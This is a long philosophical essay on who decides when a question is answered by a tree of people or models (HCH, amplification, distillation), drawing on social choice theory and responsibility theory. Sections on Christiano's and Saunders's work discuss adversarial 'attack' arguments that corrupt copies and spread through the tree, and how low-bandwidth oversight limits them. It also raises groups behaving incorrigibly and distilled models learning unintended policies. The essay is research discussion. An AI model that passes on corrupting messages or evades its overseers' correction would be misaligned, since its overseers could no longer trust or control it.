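The guarantee no longer holds when different people judge different questions, because no one belongs to all the majorities. The foundation might happen to put all three type 1 checkers on the panel that asks whether the project works, all three type 3 checkers on value, and all three type 2 checkers on harm. Every panel would then say yes unanimously, even though all nine people would have refused the grant.

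List's preferred solution is to give up systematicity by settling the premises first. The foundation's tree does this, and it also gives up anonymity, since only the panel on harm has a say about harm.

The theorem covers only yes-or-no judgments. List and Pettit set aside degrees of confidence, so the theorem does not apply to a tree whose nodes return probabilities or paragraphs of reasoning, although someone in such a tree still has to combine these outputs.

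### A view that no member holds

List and Pettit (2008), in *Group agency and supervenience*, conclude from the theorem that a rational group's judgment on a proposition cannot generally be a function of its members' judgments on that same proposition. It has to be a function of their judgments on many propositions taken together. They think this leaves nothing mysterious about groups, because the group's view still rests entirely on its members' contributions. But someone who knows what every member thinks about funding the project may still not know what the group will conclude about it.

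The grant shows how this can happen. Nine people of type 1 would all oppose funding, as the original nine checkers do, but their harm panel would vote no and the foundation would refuse. The two groups have identical views on whether to fund but reach opposite decisions.

In a divided tree the outcome also depends on who gets which question, and List points out that the procedure is sensitive to the choice of specialists. The size of the effect is easy to work out for the grant. If the foundation draws lots to assign its nine checkers to panels, there are

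9! / (3! × 3! × 3!) = 1,680

possible allocations. In 866 of them, about 52%, all three panels say yes. So the nine people keep exactly the same opinions, and whether the project gets its money is close to a coin toss. This is good evidence that the answer is not simply the members' view. It is awkward for anyone who wants to call it the group's view, though, because the group of nine is the same in all 1,680 cases. A defender has to say that the group consists of its members plus its seating plan.

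According to Kang's survey of the debate, *Can Groups Be Agents?* (2015), Kurt Sylvan objected to the general account on the grounds that a group's beliefs reduce to patterns in what its members accept. List and Pettit replied that groups form beliefs in many ways, and that members accept the result only after the group has formed it. Their reply fits an ordinary committee, whose members hear the outcome and then go along with it or resign. The checkers in a tree may never learn the outcome, which makes it harder to reduce the tree's answer to what they accept, but also removes one of the usual signs that a group endorses a belief.

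*Accounting for groups* (Alexander and Morley, 2021) argues that the theorem's requirements are not natural, either as a description of how groups judge or as rules for how they should. That objection does not carry over easily to trees, because there somebody writes down a function from the nodes' answers to the final answer.

Kang's own objection applies better to trees. He argues that List and Pettit face a dilemma. Either a group's attitudes are not a function of its members' attitudes, or they are, and the function's output is not an attitude that the group holds as an agent. A bound top only applies a function to the answers it receives. If Kang is right, the tree produced the result, and calling it the group's opinion adds nothing.

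### Reports from below

Two older accounts of organisations reach a similar conclusion without the formal logic. Herbert Simon observed in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that one person hardly ever makes an organisation's decision alone. A particular official may take final responsibility, but the facts and aims behind the choice come from many others, and Simon called the result a composite decision. One of his examples is the design of a British battleship. The naval staff set out the speed, range, guns and armour they want, the constructors work out the resulting size and cost, and the design emerges as the two sides adjust to each other.

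Simon thought a decision was too large a unit for studying organisations, and that one should trace its premises instead. Tracing premises answers the source test well because it shows who contributed what. It doesn't require the group to have a mind, and someone who thought nobody had made the decision as a whole could accept Simon's account.

Peter French drew the stronger conclusion in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), arguing that a corporation can have intentions of its own because it has an internal decision structure. The structure consists of an organisation chart and rules for recognising when a decision counts as the corporation's. He imagined three executives deciding whether an oil company should join a uranium cartel, with many reports from lower levels to draw on. Each executive may vote for private reasons, and one may have taken a bribe. French held that if they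 follow the procedure and the result fits established company policy, then the company joined the cartel for its own reasons.

The foundation has both parts of such a structure, so on French's account the grant is the foundation's own act, and the checkers' private opposition matters no more than the executives' private motives. But Kang criticizes French and others for inferring that groups are agents from the responsibility they seem to bear, without first saying what an agent is. Every tree has a chart and a rule by construction, so if these were enough, every tree would count as making decisions.

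### Whether a tree lasts long enough to decide

List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) starts by defining an agent. As Kang summarises it, an agent has states that represent how things are (beliefs), states that specify how it wants things to be (desires), and the capacity to act on the world when the two don't match. List adds that an agent's behaviour must robustly satisfy conditions of rationality, which rules out a crowd of strangers who happen to be in Leicester Square together but may admit a well-organised committee.

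Belief is the easiest attitude to attribute to a tree. List thinks a group may count as capable of belief if its structure lets it make public declarations, as a court or an expert panel does when it issues a joint report. A tree's answer is a kind of declaration. For a purely factual question, such as whether the project works, meeting this low standard may be enough to call the answer the group's judgment.

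Funding a project also requires a goal, and the tree has none of its own. The three conditions come from the foundation, which had them before anyone recruited a checker and will still have them after the checkers finish. Each checker may have wanted only to answer one question correctly. The tree also cannot pay out money, so the foundation has to act on the answer.

Consistency over time is harder still. List and Pettit describe a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier announcements bear on that decision. Groups with purposes routinely face this situation. Suppose one of the foundation's trees concludes in January that projects without local staff never work, and in June a new tree, with new checkers, approves a project without local staff.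 Nobody in June did anything wrong, because nobody knew of the January finding.

A defender might answer that a tree's rules fix how it would respond to any question, so we can check whether all its possible answers are consistent even if no run remembers another. But an HCH tree's answers can be inconsistent. When Hugh is 70% confident of each of the three conditions, his tree answers yes to each one separately, and no when asked whether the project meets them all. These four answers are inconsistent by List and Pettit's standard.

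List and Pettit concede that real people will not often meet that standard, and Hugh on his own would give the same four answers. But Hugh can notice the clash and do something about it, such as explaining that "yes" meant "probably", while no one in separate runs of a tree has occasion to notice it.

Unlike a single tree, the foundation can keep a file, show January's finding to June's checkers, and withdraw one of the two decisions when they conflict. It also has the goals and the bank account. So where an organisation runs the trees, it is a much better candidate for a group agent than any single tree, and a tree is one of the ways it makes decisions. The grant is then the foundation's decision in the same sense as if its trustees had voted on it. If a private person runs a tree of models one afternoon and deletes the logs, there is no organisation to hold the view, and it is hard to see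 what "the group" would refer to.

Distillation changes this because it produces a lasting model, which answers many questions from one set of learned habits. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List compares corporations with AI systems and regards both as non-human, goal-directed agents that can make a difference in the world. He tentatively suggests that either might be fit to bear responsibility under certain conditions. On that view, a distilled model could have a better claim to its answers than the tree it learned them from, if it had goals. But its claim would differ from the group's, because the model would be a single agent that had learned from a group.

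### A bureaucracy staffed by one man

List and Pettit take the members' judgments as given and ask how to combine them. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who has worked in growing organisations, focuses more on what happens at the lower levels before anything reaches the top. He compared HCH to a bureaucracy and argued that people are optimistic about HCH because they misunderstand why bureaucracies fail.

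In Wentworth's experience, lower-level staff decide a great deal. Bosses cannot write instructions that cover every odd case and have no time to decide those cases themselves, so subordinates make judgment calls all day, as judges do when a statute is unclear. He does not blame selfishness for the failures of bureaucracies, since most people in the organisations he knew meant well. Government intelligence agencies exist to inform the person at the top, much as HCH would, and he thinks they work no better than other bureaucracies.

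His own explanation is that good ways of dividing a problem are scarce. Software engineers, for example, often solve the wrong problem even after their boss has explained all of it. People who don't know a subject also struggle to tell whose answer is good and who the experts are. If they delegate the choice of expert, they face the same difficulty in choosing the delegate.

Defenders of HCH replied that the comparison leaves out its most important feature, that the nodes share the same values. Real organisations have to guard against self-interested members, and HCH would not. A capable and cautious Hugh could also devote more than 99% of the tree's effort to checking. He could pass the question down unchanged to many teams, have them criticise one another, and let any node look back at the question above its own. One participant, himself doubtful about HCH, argued that the standard economic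 theories of why organisations waste effort assume that people want different things, and that most of the waste in those models disappears without that assumption. He asked why shared goals and unlimited free labour would not be enough.

Wentworth replied that the start-ups he had worked in had plenty of trouble coordinating, even though they had around twenty people who broadly wanted the same thing. He added that people tend to play down evidence against their own answers by reflex, and that copies of a person would do the same. Another participant described housemates during the pandemic who trusted one another completely but spent hours each week negotiating rules about going out. They did better once each paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on. The charge worked because it made clear how much risk their outings posed to the others, which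 goodwill alone had not done.

The replies argue persuasively that copies of Hugh won't fight over budgets, but they deal less well with what the Hugh at the top doesn't know. A copy on the harm panel still has to decide whether two years of building noise counts as harm, and the Hugh at the top receives only the word "yes". If the copy judged as the top Hugh would have with the same file, the decision is recognisably Hugh's, although the top Hugh never made it. If a stranger sits on the harm panel instead, nothing ties the ruling on noise to the person at the top, and the best reason to call it the foundation's is that the foundation appointed the panel and will stand by its finding.

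## The view that the answer belongs to those who designed the scheme

Before any checker opened the file, somebody at the foundation chose the three conditions, gave each one to a separate panel and ruled that two votes out of three would settle a panel's verdict. One could say that whoever made those choices decided the grant, and that the people in the tree only worked out what the choices implied. Such choices can change the result. The foundation's result depended on who sat on which panel, and in Ought's movie-review experiments the verdict changed with the settings the experimenters had picked.

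Still, designers who write three conditions and leave nine people to apply them have supplied only part of the answer. Their claim to it grows as they leave less for the nodes to work out.

### Bob, Alice and the manual

William Saunders, an alignment researcher, described three ways of picturing HCH while asking why anyone should expect it to be safe. The pictures differ in whose judgement goes into an answer, so they also help to settle that question.

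He called one picture "Mechanical Turk", after the online marketplace for small paid tasks. In it, a hired worker named Bob receives a question in ordinary language, sends sub-questions to other workers, and uses their replies to write an answer. Bob sees only his own question and thinks about it briefly. If the question is whether two years of building noise count as harm, Bob answers as he sees fit, so the judgement is his.

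In "Lookup Table", a research team led by Alice writes down 100 million queries that, the team claims, capture all human reasoning. For each query, the team also writes the sub-questions to ask and simple code to combine the replies. The "human" in HCH is then a call to this table, and there is no Bob. Alice's team settled the noise question when it wrote the relevant entries, perhaps years before anyone applied for the grant. Because the team also wrote the rule for combining replies, every node is as bound as a bound top node.

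"Overseer's Manual" reintroduces Bob, who studies and applies a manual that Alice's team has written on how to split questions. The team monitors his work and knows from many experiments how people like him tend to behave. Saunders says that Bob is in effect a compressed lookup table, needed only because the full table would be too large to write down. If the manual classes any disturbance of more than a year as harm, Bob will answer that the noise is harmful. Most of the judgement in that answer belongs to Alice's team, and Bob's own contribution is to recognise building noise as a disturbance.

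The pictures also differ in what one would check before trusting the tree. Under the Mechanical Turk picture, one would check Bob's good intentions and human way of reasoning, and under the other two, the team's expertise, proofs and tests. Saunders thought the Mechanical Turk picture incomplete, because a growing tree of well-meaning Bobs might hand control to an unsafe process, deliberately or by accident, and careful design beforehand could prevent that. If he is right, the most trustworthy trees are those in which the designers did much of the thinking.

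### A message that spreads

The strongest reason for taking judgement away from Bob is a security problem that Christiano describes in *Universality and security amplification*. He imagines many copies of himself working together. Once in a million days, one copy might feel an irresistible urge to sabotage the work. A large group can cope with that, because two copies will hardly ever feel the urge at once. But a clever argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work will persuade ten copies if all ten read it. Christiano calls such an argument an attack.

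A corrupted copy can also try to pass the argument that corrupted it on to the others, as Saunders (2018) explained in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. The more copies work on a problem, the more likely it is that one of them goes wrong, and an adversary could plant such an argument in the original input.

Saunders distinguished two versions of the overseer that respond to this danger differently. In high-bandwidth oversight, a person has between 15 minutes and a day, can read as much of the input as time allows, and accepts any request in ordinary language. The main requirement is that the person tries to be helpful. In low-bandwidth oversight, every message a node reads, including the original question and the replies from the nodes below it, must belong to a fixed, finite set. Nodes pass anything larger through the tree as a pointer, without opening it.

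Suppose a node on the harm panel receives the question "Does [a] mention an injury?", where [a] points to a 200-page file. It asks other nodes the same question about each half of [a], and they divide their halves again, until someone reads a single phrase. The first node gets a few short replies and never sees the file.

Christiano estimated how large the set could safely be from the number of messages a team could test. One person writing a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, and ten people produce 2 million. He thinks that deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so a team could fairly easily check the equivalent of 100 million random queries. He felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ queries would contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and was unsure where in between attacks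 would start.

A choice among 10⁸ messages carries about 27 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a choice among 10³⁰ carries about 100. Saunders worked out roughly how much a node could read at each size:

| | 10⁸ messages (27 bits) | 10³⁰ messages (100 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
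| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| A greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Short messages are not enough, because the pieces also have to get simpler as the tree splits them. Christiano measures the complexity of a query Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability that he would come up with Q if someone asked him to pick a query at random. Half the time, he supposes, he would pick by taking a random query and then choosing one of its sub-queries. The sub-query "When did [a] happen?" might come from asking whether [a] helped to cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Many parents can lead to the same sub-query, so it is more probable than any one of them, and therefore simpler, as long as no parent accounts for more than 1/(2N) of their combined probability, where N is the number of sub-queries each parent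 has. If N is 16, the limit is 1 in 32, and each sub-query must discard about 5 bits of information about its parent.

Christiano's argument works when a node cannot guess with much confidence which question it is helping to answer. This counts against the idea that the workers decide, because a checker who can't tell whether he is helping to assess a grant or to catalogue a library has no view about the grant that could affect the answer.

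### Why a table could do Bob's job

If Bob can receive only a fixed set of messages, one could record his reply to each one in advance and use the record in his place. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that a tree of lookup tables could do some task should also doubt that a tree of low-bandwidth people could do it. At Christiano's rate of 200,000 queries a year, recording 10⁸ replies would take 500 person-years, a large but possible project. A table of 10³⁰ replies could exist only in principle.

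The argument does not by itself show that the answer belongs to the designers. Christiano describes a giant lookup table of human responses. With such a table, nobody needs to decide anything once the question arrives, but either Hugh or Alice's team could have made the decision earlier. If the team simply recorded what Hugh would say, the entries are still his, even if he is asleep when the table is used.

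The kind of skill required for the entries supports the team's claim. Christiano gives an example involving corrigibility, which roughly means being helpful to users while keeping them in control. Suppose a tree is used to decide what an AI should do for its user. One node asks, "What does the user want?", and another asks what behaviour is best according to those values. Both steps look harmless. But the reply to the first is only a rough description of what the user wants, and the action that scores highest on it may be one that the user would have stopped.

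Christiano's preferred wording gives the tree its best guess about the user's values and asks what it should do given that guess. The wording matters because a plan that is simply best by some fixed values includes no reason to check whether those values are right. Saunders and Wei Dai both knew the scheme well and still misread the example when Christiano first gave it, so a sensible Bob would probably not find the safer wording on his own. Christiano agrees that the person at the node needs more than good sense, and he expects the scheme to go well only if researchers first make progress on the theory.

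This is why Saunders stopped describing the low-bandwidth version as an AI that learns to reason from humans. In his view, people have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI then learns from that. Before running the tree, they need to know how to break tasks into tiny pieces safely, what corrigibility is, and how to reduce solving philosophical problems to a procedure that lookup tables could carry out. With high bandwidth, the organisers could leave at least part of this to the people in the tree. A very able person given a summary of the relevant factors might decide well without anyone having a theory of good decisions.

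The same shift appears in a comment under Dai's post on this subject. Dai doubted that someone with a few minutes and a few words could spot an ambiguity in a request. The commenter replied that the question should instead be whether a community of AI researchers, with a long time to think, could train that person and some assistants to spot it. Dai could imagine only training that amounted to telling people to execute a hand-coded algorithm. He asked whether the scheme was using people as "human transistors", and why its designers did not program a computer instead.

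### What Bob still adds

Christiano gave two answers. The first was that people who read only short messages can still respond in far more varied ways than any program written by hand. The second, which he thought more important, was that researchers might find an algorithm that works but is far too slow to use, and amplification could turn it into something fast enough to compete. Dai pointed out that this second advantage does not require a human, since the algorithm could take Hugh's place from the start. Christiano accepted that another way of approximating the algorithm would do just as well if it could compete with ordinary machine learning, but he knew of none.

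He also estimated that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it will use an explicit core of reasoning that researchers understand, and a 50% chance that it will use a messy core learned from humans. He was not talking about ownership, but the estimate is relevant to it because the main source of the tree's reasoning is the people who wrote the core if it is explicit, and the copied person if it is messy.

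A person at a node can also catch mistakes that a table would miss. If a question arrives with "ham" typed for "harm", Bob reads it correctly, whereas a table may have no entry for it. Alice's team could add entries for misspelt questions, and a thousand more to check that nothing has gone wrong, but it has to anticipate each kind of error. The strength of this reply depends on how much Bob can read. There is little to notice in ten words, but if he can read the whole file, he might notice that the applicant's budget doesn't add up and mention it without being asked.

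The high-bandwidth version leaves a good deal of judgement to the nodes. Saunders lists this as one of its advantages, since people would bring their common sense about human motives and find solutions that other people can understand. The designers still choose whom to hire and how long each person gets, but so does any employer, and we don't usually attribute the staff's opinions to their employer. One later defender of HCH thought that it needs high bandwidth and doubted that the low-bandwidth version could do very much. Anyone who agrees needs another protection against messages that spread through the tree, and has less reason to call the answer the designers'.

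### Knowledge that nobody can split

Some of what people know comes into play only when they look at a whole task. Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, gives the example of a fluent translator. Her knowledge may be stored in the connections of her brain in a form she can't inspect, so she can use it only when she sees a sentence in context. If a tree splits the sentence among copies of her, none of them can use that knowledge. This makes Saunders's comparison between Bob and a trained translator awkward for the designers' view, because the translator can translate sentences her trainers never saw by using knowledge that nobody put in a manual.

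Christiano credits Dai with the example and proposes to keep splitting tasks even though translation gets worse, to the point where the tree may contain no knowledge of French and can only recommend a dictionary. He calls the person at the node an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries.

Dai argues that the problem goes well beyond translation, because working out what a request means and weighing a user's wishes against their interests also rely on knowledge that people can't put into words. An overseer who works in small pieces would misread ambiguous requests without realising they were ambiguous. Christiano called this a reasonable objection to his best guess about how amplification could work, but not a decisive one. Dai later noted that he had used "corrigibility" in a somewhat different sense from Christiano's, which weakens his conclusion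 about corrigibility but doesn't affect his point about implicit knowledge.

Christiano thinks a tree can recover some lost abilities in another way. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue before a judge about what an image shows. One debater says that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then that the left ear is bounded by two lines meeting at 60 degrees, and so on, until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to look at. He believes the honest debater can win quite easily, and that a tree could therefore classify images by following the same steps in reverse.

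When a person glances at the photograph and sees a cat, that judgement is their own. In the tree, nobody sees a cat; one person sees a dark pixel, and another learns that two lines meet at 60 degrees. The steps from lines to ears and from ears to cats depend on an explicit account of what cats look like, and most of the credit for the answer goes to whoever supplied that account.

The content of an answer need not come from the designers. A tree that can no longer translate French on its own can consult dictionaries, databases and human translators, and Christiano hopes that it would learn a good policy for using these sources. In that case the translation's content comes from dictionary writers who had nothing to do with the tree, and the designers supply at most the policy. Dai replied that if the nodes contribute only literal-minded work, it is unclear what the tree offers over training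 a model directly on the outside sources.

### Questions that Alice never saw

Even where Alice's team wrote every entry, it never considered the foundation's application. It judged that a year of disturbance counts as harm, without knowing that this would one day keep a particular village from getting its new school. Similarly, programmers may have written every line of a chess program that beats them, but they did not choose the winning move and could not have found it.

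Alice could also reject what her own entries produce, even if she has approved each of them. The tree may combine thousands of them in an order she never considered and return an answer that she would refuse on reading the file. Hugh had the same problem when he was 70% confident that each of the three conditions held and the tree made a grant that he would have turned down. Testing reduces the danger but cannot remove it, because 10⁸ entries can be combined in vastly more than 10⁸ ways. Christiano raises a related worry, that a group can behave incorrigibly even when every individual in it behaves well.

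How far the answer belongs to the designers therefore depends on the question. When the rules allow only one result and the designers know what it is, as with the product of two numbers, they have in effect answered before anyone asks. When the result would surprise them, it is more accurate to say that they chose only the method for answering. They can still deserve blame for a bad outcome, because someone who sets up a careless procedure is responsible for its results even without choosing them.

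### After distillation

Distillation removes the nodes from the finished system, and it isn't obvious whose judgement remains. Suppose the foundation runs its tree on several thousand old applications and trains a model on the files and its verdicts. The model reads a new file and answers yes or no, without panels or votes.

If the new application resembles the old ones and the training went well, the model returns the verdict that the tree would have returned. The foundation then gets the same answer more cheaply, and whoever had the best claim to the tree's verdict has the best claim to the model's. The model gets its beliefs about works, value and harm from the workers, and the conditions and the way of combining them from the designers.

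But training can add something that neither group intended. The nine checkers approved the grant under about 52% of the possible seating plans. Suppose the training data contain many such projects, each with a newly drawn seating plan, and the model sees only the files. It can learn at most that approval is slightly more likely than refusal. If it always returns the more likely verdict, it will approve every project of this kind. All nine checkers would oppose that policy, and the designers never wrote it down. The designers could have foreseen it, since they chose to train a model that gives the more likely verdict, but the policy came from the training and not from any rule of the tree.

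Applications unlike the old ones are harder cases. Suppose a project hurts no person but drains a wetland, and no checker has ever considered wetlands and no rule mentions them. The model will still produce an answer from whatever regularities it picked up. That answer can't express the workers' or the designers' judgement about wetlands, because they made none. Christiano remarked in the discussion of Dai's post that an aligned human can still train an unaligned AI. A commenter on Saunders's post distinguished between defining a good target and hitting it, using evolution as an example. Selection for passing on genes was a clear enough target, but it produced human beings, who want many other things.

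By the source test, the wetland answer is the model's own. Whether a model can own a judgement in any richer sense depends on whether it is an agent, and List's conditions for agency include having goals. Comparing the model's answer with the tree's answer to the same question would show how far the model has departed from the tree. This check is weaker in iterated amplification, because nobody ever ran the full tree. The overseer can only split the question once and put the pieces to the model, so the model's habits affect both answers.

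Christiano expected the tree to store facts and theories as large trees of messages, and the model to work on compressed versions that an overseer could unpack. People could then inspect the information the model was working on, but not how the network got from it to an answer. Dai then asked whether a model distilled from a tree that translates would be any less opaque than one trained directly on pairs of sentences. If not, the designers' explicit reasoning could produce every training answer and still be impossible to find in the finished model.

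### Two rules and a million moves

The clearest existing example of an Overseer's Manual comes from a system with no people in it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, researchers from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin set out to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs. The player moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

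The researchers had each model call make a single move. The call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system passed both to the next call, which received no other history.

The researchers wrote the strategy into every prompt. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disc, the model must move that disc one peg clockwise. Otherwise it must make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc where it is. The researchers chose an existing, standard method, the one language models most often suggested when nobody gave them a strategy. They supplied it to test whether models can execute a plan, separately from whether they can think of one. The method leaves no choices open, so the researchers knew the correct move at every step, and they used that knowledge to measure how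 often various models erred before running the whole task.

The system settled each move by a vote among replies from a fairly small model, GPT-4.1 mini, with a required lead of three. It threw away replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (fragments of text about the size of a short word), since long replies tended to come from a model that had confused itself. Suppose that a reply is correct with probability p and that all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. With a required lead of k votes, the correct move wins with probability

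1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If one reply in 1,000 is wrong, then without voting the system would make about 1,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle. With k = 3, the chance of choosing wrongly at any one step falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle falls to about one in 1,000.

These votes are unlike those of the foundation's checkers. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) calls them "stochastic redundancy", meaning repeated random draws that guard against error. The same model answered the same prompt several times, and there was no disagreement about how to solve the puzzle. The hardest step needed 18 votes, and sample replies for the two losing answers show the model misreading which disc lay on top of a pile.

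No single call had much control over the result. If one reply in a unanimous vote had been different, the system would have drawn a few more replies and almost certainly reached the same move. The researchers had far more control. If they had written "anticlockwise" instead of "clockwise" in the prompts, the whole tower would have ended up on the wrong peg, even if every call had followed its instructions perfectly. For this task it seems right to credit the solution to the people who chose the strategy and the method of checking, although the puzzle has only one shortest solution, so there was little for anyone to decide.

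The researchers think that giving each call only limited context makes the system safer, because the steps are easier to audit and the models have less chance to collude. Like Christiano's limit on messages, this keeps control with whoever writes the prompts.

They also tried a version in which the models do more of the planning. Some calls propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others vote on the proposals, others solve the smallest pieces, and others vote on how to combine the results. In tests on multiplication, with enough votes per step, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The researchers still defined the roles, set the vote counts and limited how often the system could split a problem. But the models chose how to split each multiplication, which the researchers had done themselves for the puzzle.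 If a similar system judged grants, the models might choose the conditions too, and the foundation's designers would have supplied only the procedure.

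## The view that nobody decides

Everyone involved in the foundation's grant can deny having decided to make it. Each checker answered one question about the project, but not whether to fund it. The designers wrote the procedure without knowing that this application would arrive. A bound top had no choice about what to do with three yeses. One could conclude that nobody decided to make the grant, and that it followed from the rules and nine separate opinions.

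### Many hands

Governments have the same difficulty. Many officials contribute to a policy in many ways, so it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands.

In *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), Thompson prefers to hold individual officials responsible for an outcome insofar as they caused it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects the two usual answers, which place responsibility on the hierarchy or on the organisation as a whole, but he does not conclude that nobody is responsible.

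Thompson's criteria work less well for a tree, because its design gives almost everyone an excuse. An official who receives an odd request can usually ask what it is for. In low-bandwidth oversight, the designers withhold that information on purpose, so a checker can truthfully claim ignorance. A bound top can claim something close to compulsion, although she could have refused the job. The criteria might therefore identify several responsible people in a ministry but none in a tree that did the same work.

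The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees call an outcome for which nobody is responsible a responsibility void. In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2017) they also study fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. They show that, for a large class of situations, a non-dictatorial procedure can rule out voids only if it allows fragmentation. Responsibility for the grant fragments easily, because the harm panel can be responsible for the finding of no harm and the value panel for the finding of good value. That still leaves open who is responsible for awarding the money.

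Braham and van Hees are also wary of declaring voids, and in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) they call it "too quick" to conclude that joint action leaves a shortfall in individual responsibility. Whether the grant has such a shortfall depends on what "responsible" means.

### Could anyone have stopped the grant?

The computer scientists Naumov and Tao give an exact definition of responsibility in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025). They start from the principle, well known in philosophy, that someone is morally responsible for an act only if he could have acted differently. They take this to mean that at some point he had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. They also go beyond the principle by counting everyone who had such a strategy as responsible.

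Their example is the launch of a nuclear missile, which requires the president to give an order and then two officers to turn their keys at the same moment. If the missile flies, all three are responsible, because any of them could have stopped it alone. If the president gives no order when the country is under attack, nobody is responsible for the failure to strike back. The president could not have guaranteed a launch, since an officer might not have turned a key.

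Four terms follow from the definition:

- A responsibility gap is the set of outcomes for which no single person is responsible.
- Diffusion of responsibility occurs when two or more people are each responsible for the same outcome.
- A dictator is someone who, at some point in the process, can guarantee any of the possible outcomes whatever the others do.
- An elected dictatorship is a process in which every possible course of events includes a point where somebody is a dictator. It need not be the same person each time.

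Suppose the foundation's panels vote by sealed ballot and the top is bound. A checker on the harm panel who votes no cannot guarantee a refusal, because the other two can outvote her. The same is true of the other eight checkers, and the top has only one permitted move, so nobody is responsible for the grant. Nobody would have been responsible for a refusal either, since guaranteeing a grant would require control of all three panels.

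If each panel had only one checker, each of the three could have stopped the grant alone, so all three would be responsible for it. The foundation presumably uses three checkers per panel to protect against one careless checker, but this also prevents one careful checker from stopping a bad grant.

A free top is a dictator at the last step and is therefore responsible for whatever the foundation does, even if she only passes on what the panels reported. Naumov and Tao describe a similar case, in which a dean can settle a question herself or hand it to a committee of three that votes by secret ballot. The committee members are never responsible for the result, but the dean always is, because she could have guaranteed either answer before she delegated. A foundation director who could have judged an application herself but sent it to a tree with a bound top is in the dean's position.

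### Why somebody would have to be a dictator

For yes-or-no decisions in which everyone can see the earlier steps, Naumov and Tao prove that a process has no gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. An elected dictatorship has no gap because the dictator could always have brought about the other result.

For the other direction, a process without a gap has a first point at which someone can force one of the two results. Suppose that Ann can force a refusal there but not a grant. She can then force a refusal while the others respond in a way that never lets her force a grant. Since the process has no gap, somebody else must be responsible for that refusal, and so must have been able to force a grant at some point. That point can't come before Ann's, because nobody could force either result earlier, and it can't come after, because nobody can force a grant while Ann can still force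 a refusal. So Ann must have been able to force either result.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove a companion theorem that any process in which people act one at a time, without diffusion of responsibility, is an elected dictatorship. Suppose that Ann can either refuse an application or pass it to Bob, who can approve or refuse it. If Bob approves, both are responsible, because either could have refused. We can remove this diffusion by taking away Ann's power to refuse, which leaves Bob to decide alone, or by taking away Bob's choice, which leaves Ann to decide alone.

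The full proof reduces a process to the smallest one that gives everybody the same powers, for example by merging consecutive moves by the same person. If someone in the reduced process could either end it or leave a choice to someone else, the overlap between Ann and Bob would reappear. So without diffusion, nobody can end the process early. A similar argument shows that the last person to act must be able to choose any alternative, and is therefore a dictator.

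Responsibility can still be diffused when there is a dictator. In Naumov and Tao's simplified version of the US Constitution, Congress is a dictator because it can always override the president and so guarantee either result. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress lets the veto stand, both are responsible for the bill's failure.

### What the nodes cannot see

The theorem about diffusion assumes that everyone sees all earlier moves, but the nodes of a tree do not. Naumov and Tao point out that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator. The foundation's sealed panels also avoid it, but only because nobody is responsible for anything the panels produce.

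Their theorem about gaps allows simultaneous voting, so it covers the grant. They also extend it to processes in which people can't see earlier moves. In one example, Alice holds a long and a short straw and Bob picks one. Bob could have picked the other straw, but blaming him would be odd because he did not know which was which. So they require a responsible person to have known which strategy would prevent the outcome. For a yes-or-no process to have no gap in this sense, every course of events must still include somebody who can guarantee either result and knows how to guarantee at least one of them. A bound-top tree with sealed panels has no such person, so concealing moves does not remove its gap.

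The straws also suggest a limit on what a free top is responsible for. She knows how to prevent a grant, because she only has to say no. But suppose the tree gives a wrong answer to a question about supersymmetry, which she has never studied. She could have typed the right answer, just as Bob could have picked the other straw, but she didn't know what it was. So she is responsible for giving that answer, but not for giving a wrong one.

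The theorem about gaps fails once there are three possible results. Suppose the foundation can fund, refuse or defer an application. A panel rules out one option, and the director picks from the remaining two. Whatever she picks, she could have avoided it, so there is never a gap, yet nobody can guarantee any particular result. The panel could also have ruled out her choice, so responsibility is diffuse, as the other theorem requires. Most trees return text and have far more than three possible answers, so we can't infer that such a tree has a gap just because it has no dictator.

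### Voting in turn

The foundation might try to close its gap by having each panel vote in turn, with every member seeing the earlier votes. Each panel split 2 to 1 in favour, and who is responsible depends on when the dissenter votes:

| Votes in order | Members who could have guaranteed a refusal |
|---|---|
| no, yes, yes | the second and third |
| yes, no, yes | the third |
| yes, yes, no | nobody |

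Any one panel can stop the grant by refusing it, so we can add up the responsible people across the three panels. If the foundation draws lots for the voting order, the dissenters can fall in 27 equally likely patterns. Nobody is responsible for the grant in one of them, one person is in three, and between two and six people are in the other 23. Voting in turn therefore usually spreads responsibility over several people instead of leaving nobody responsible.

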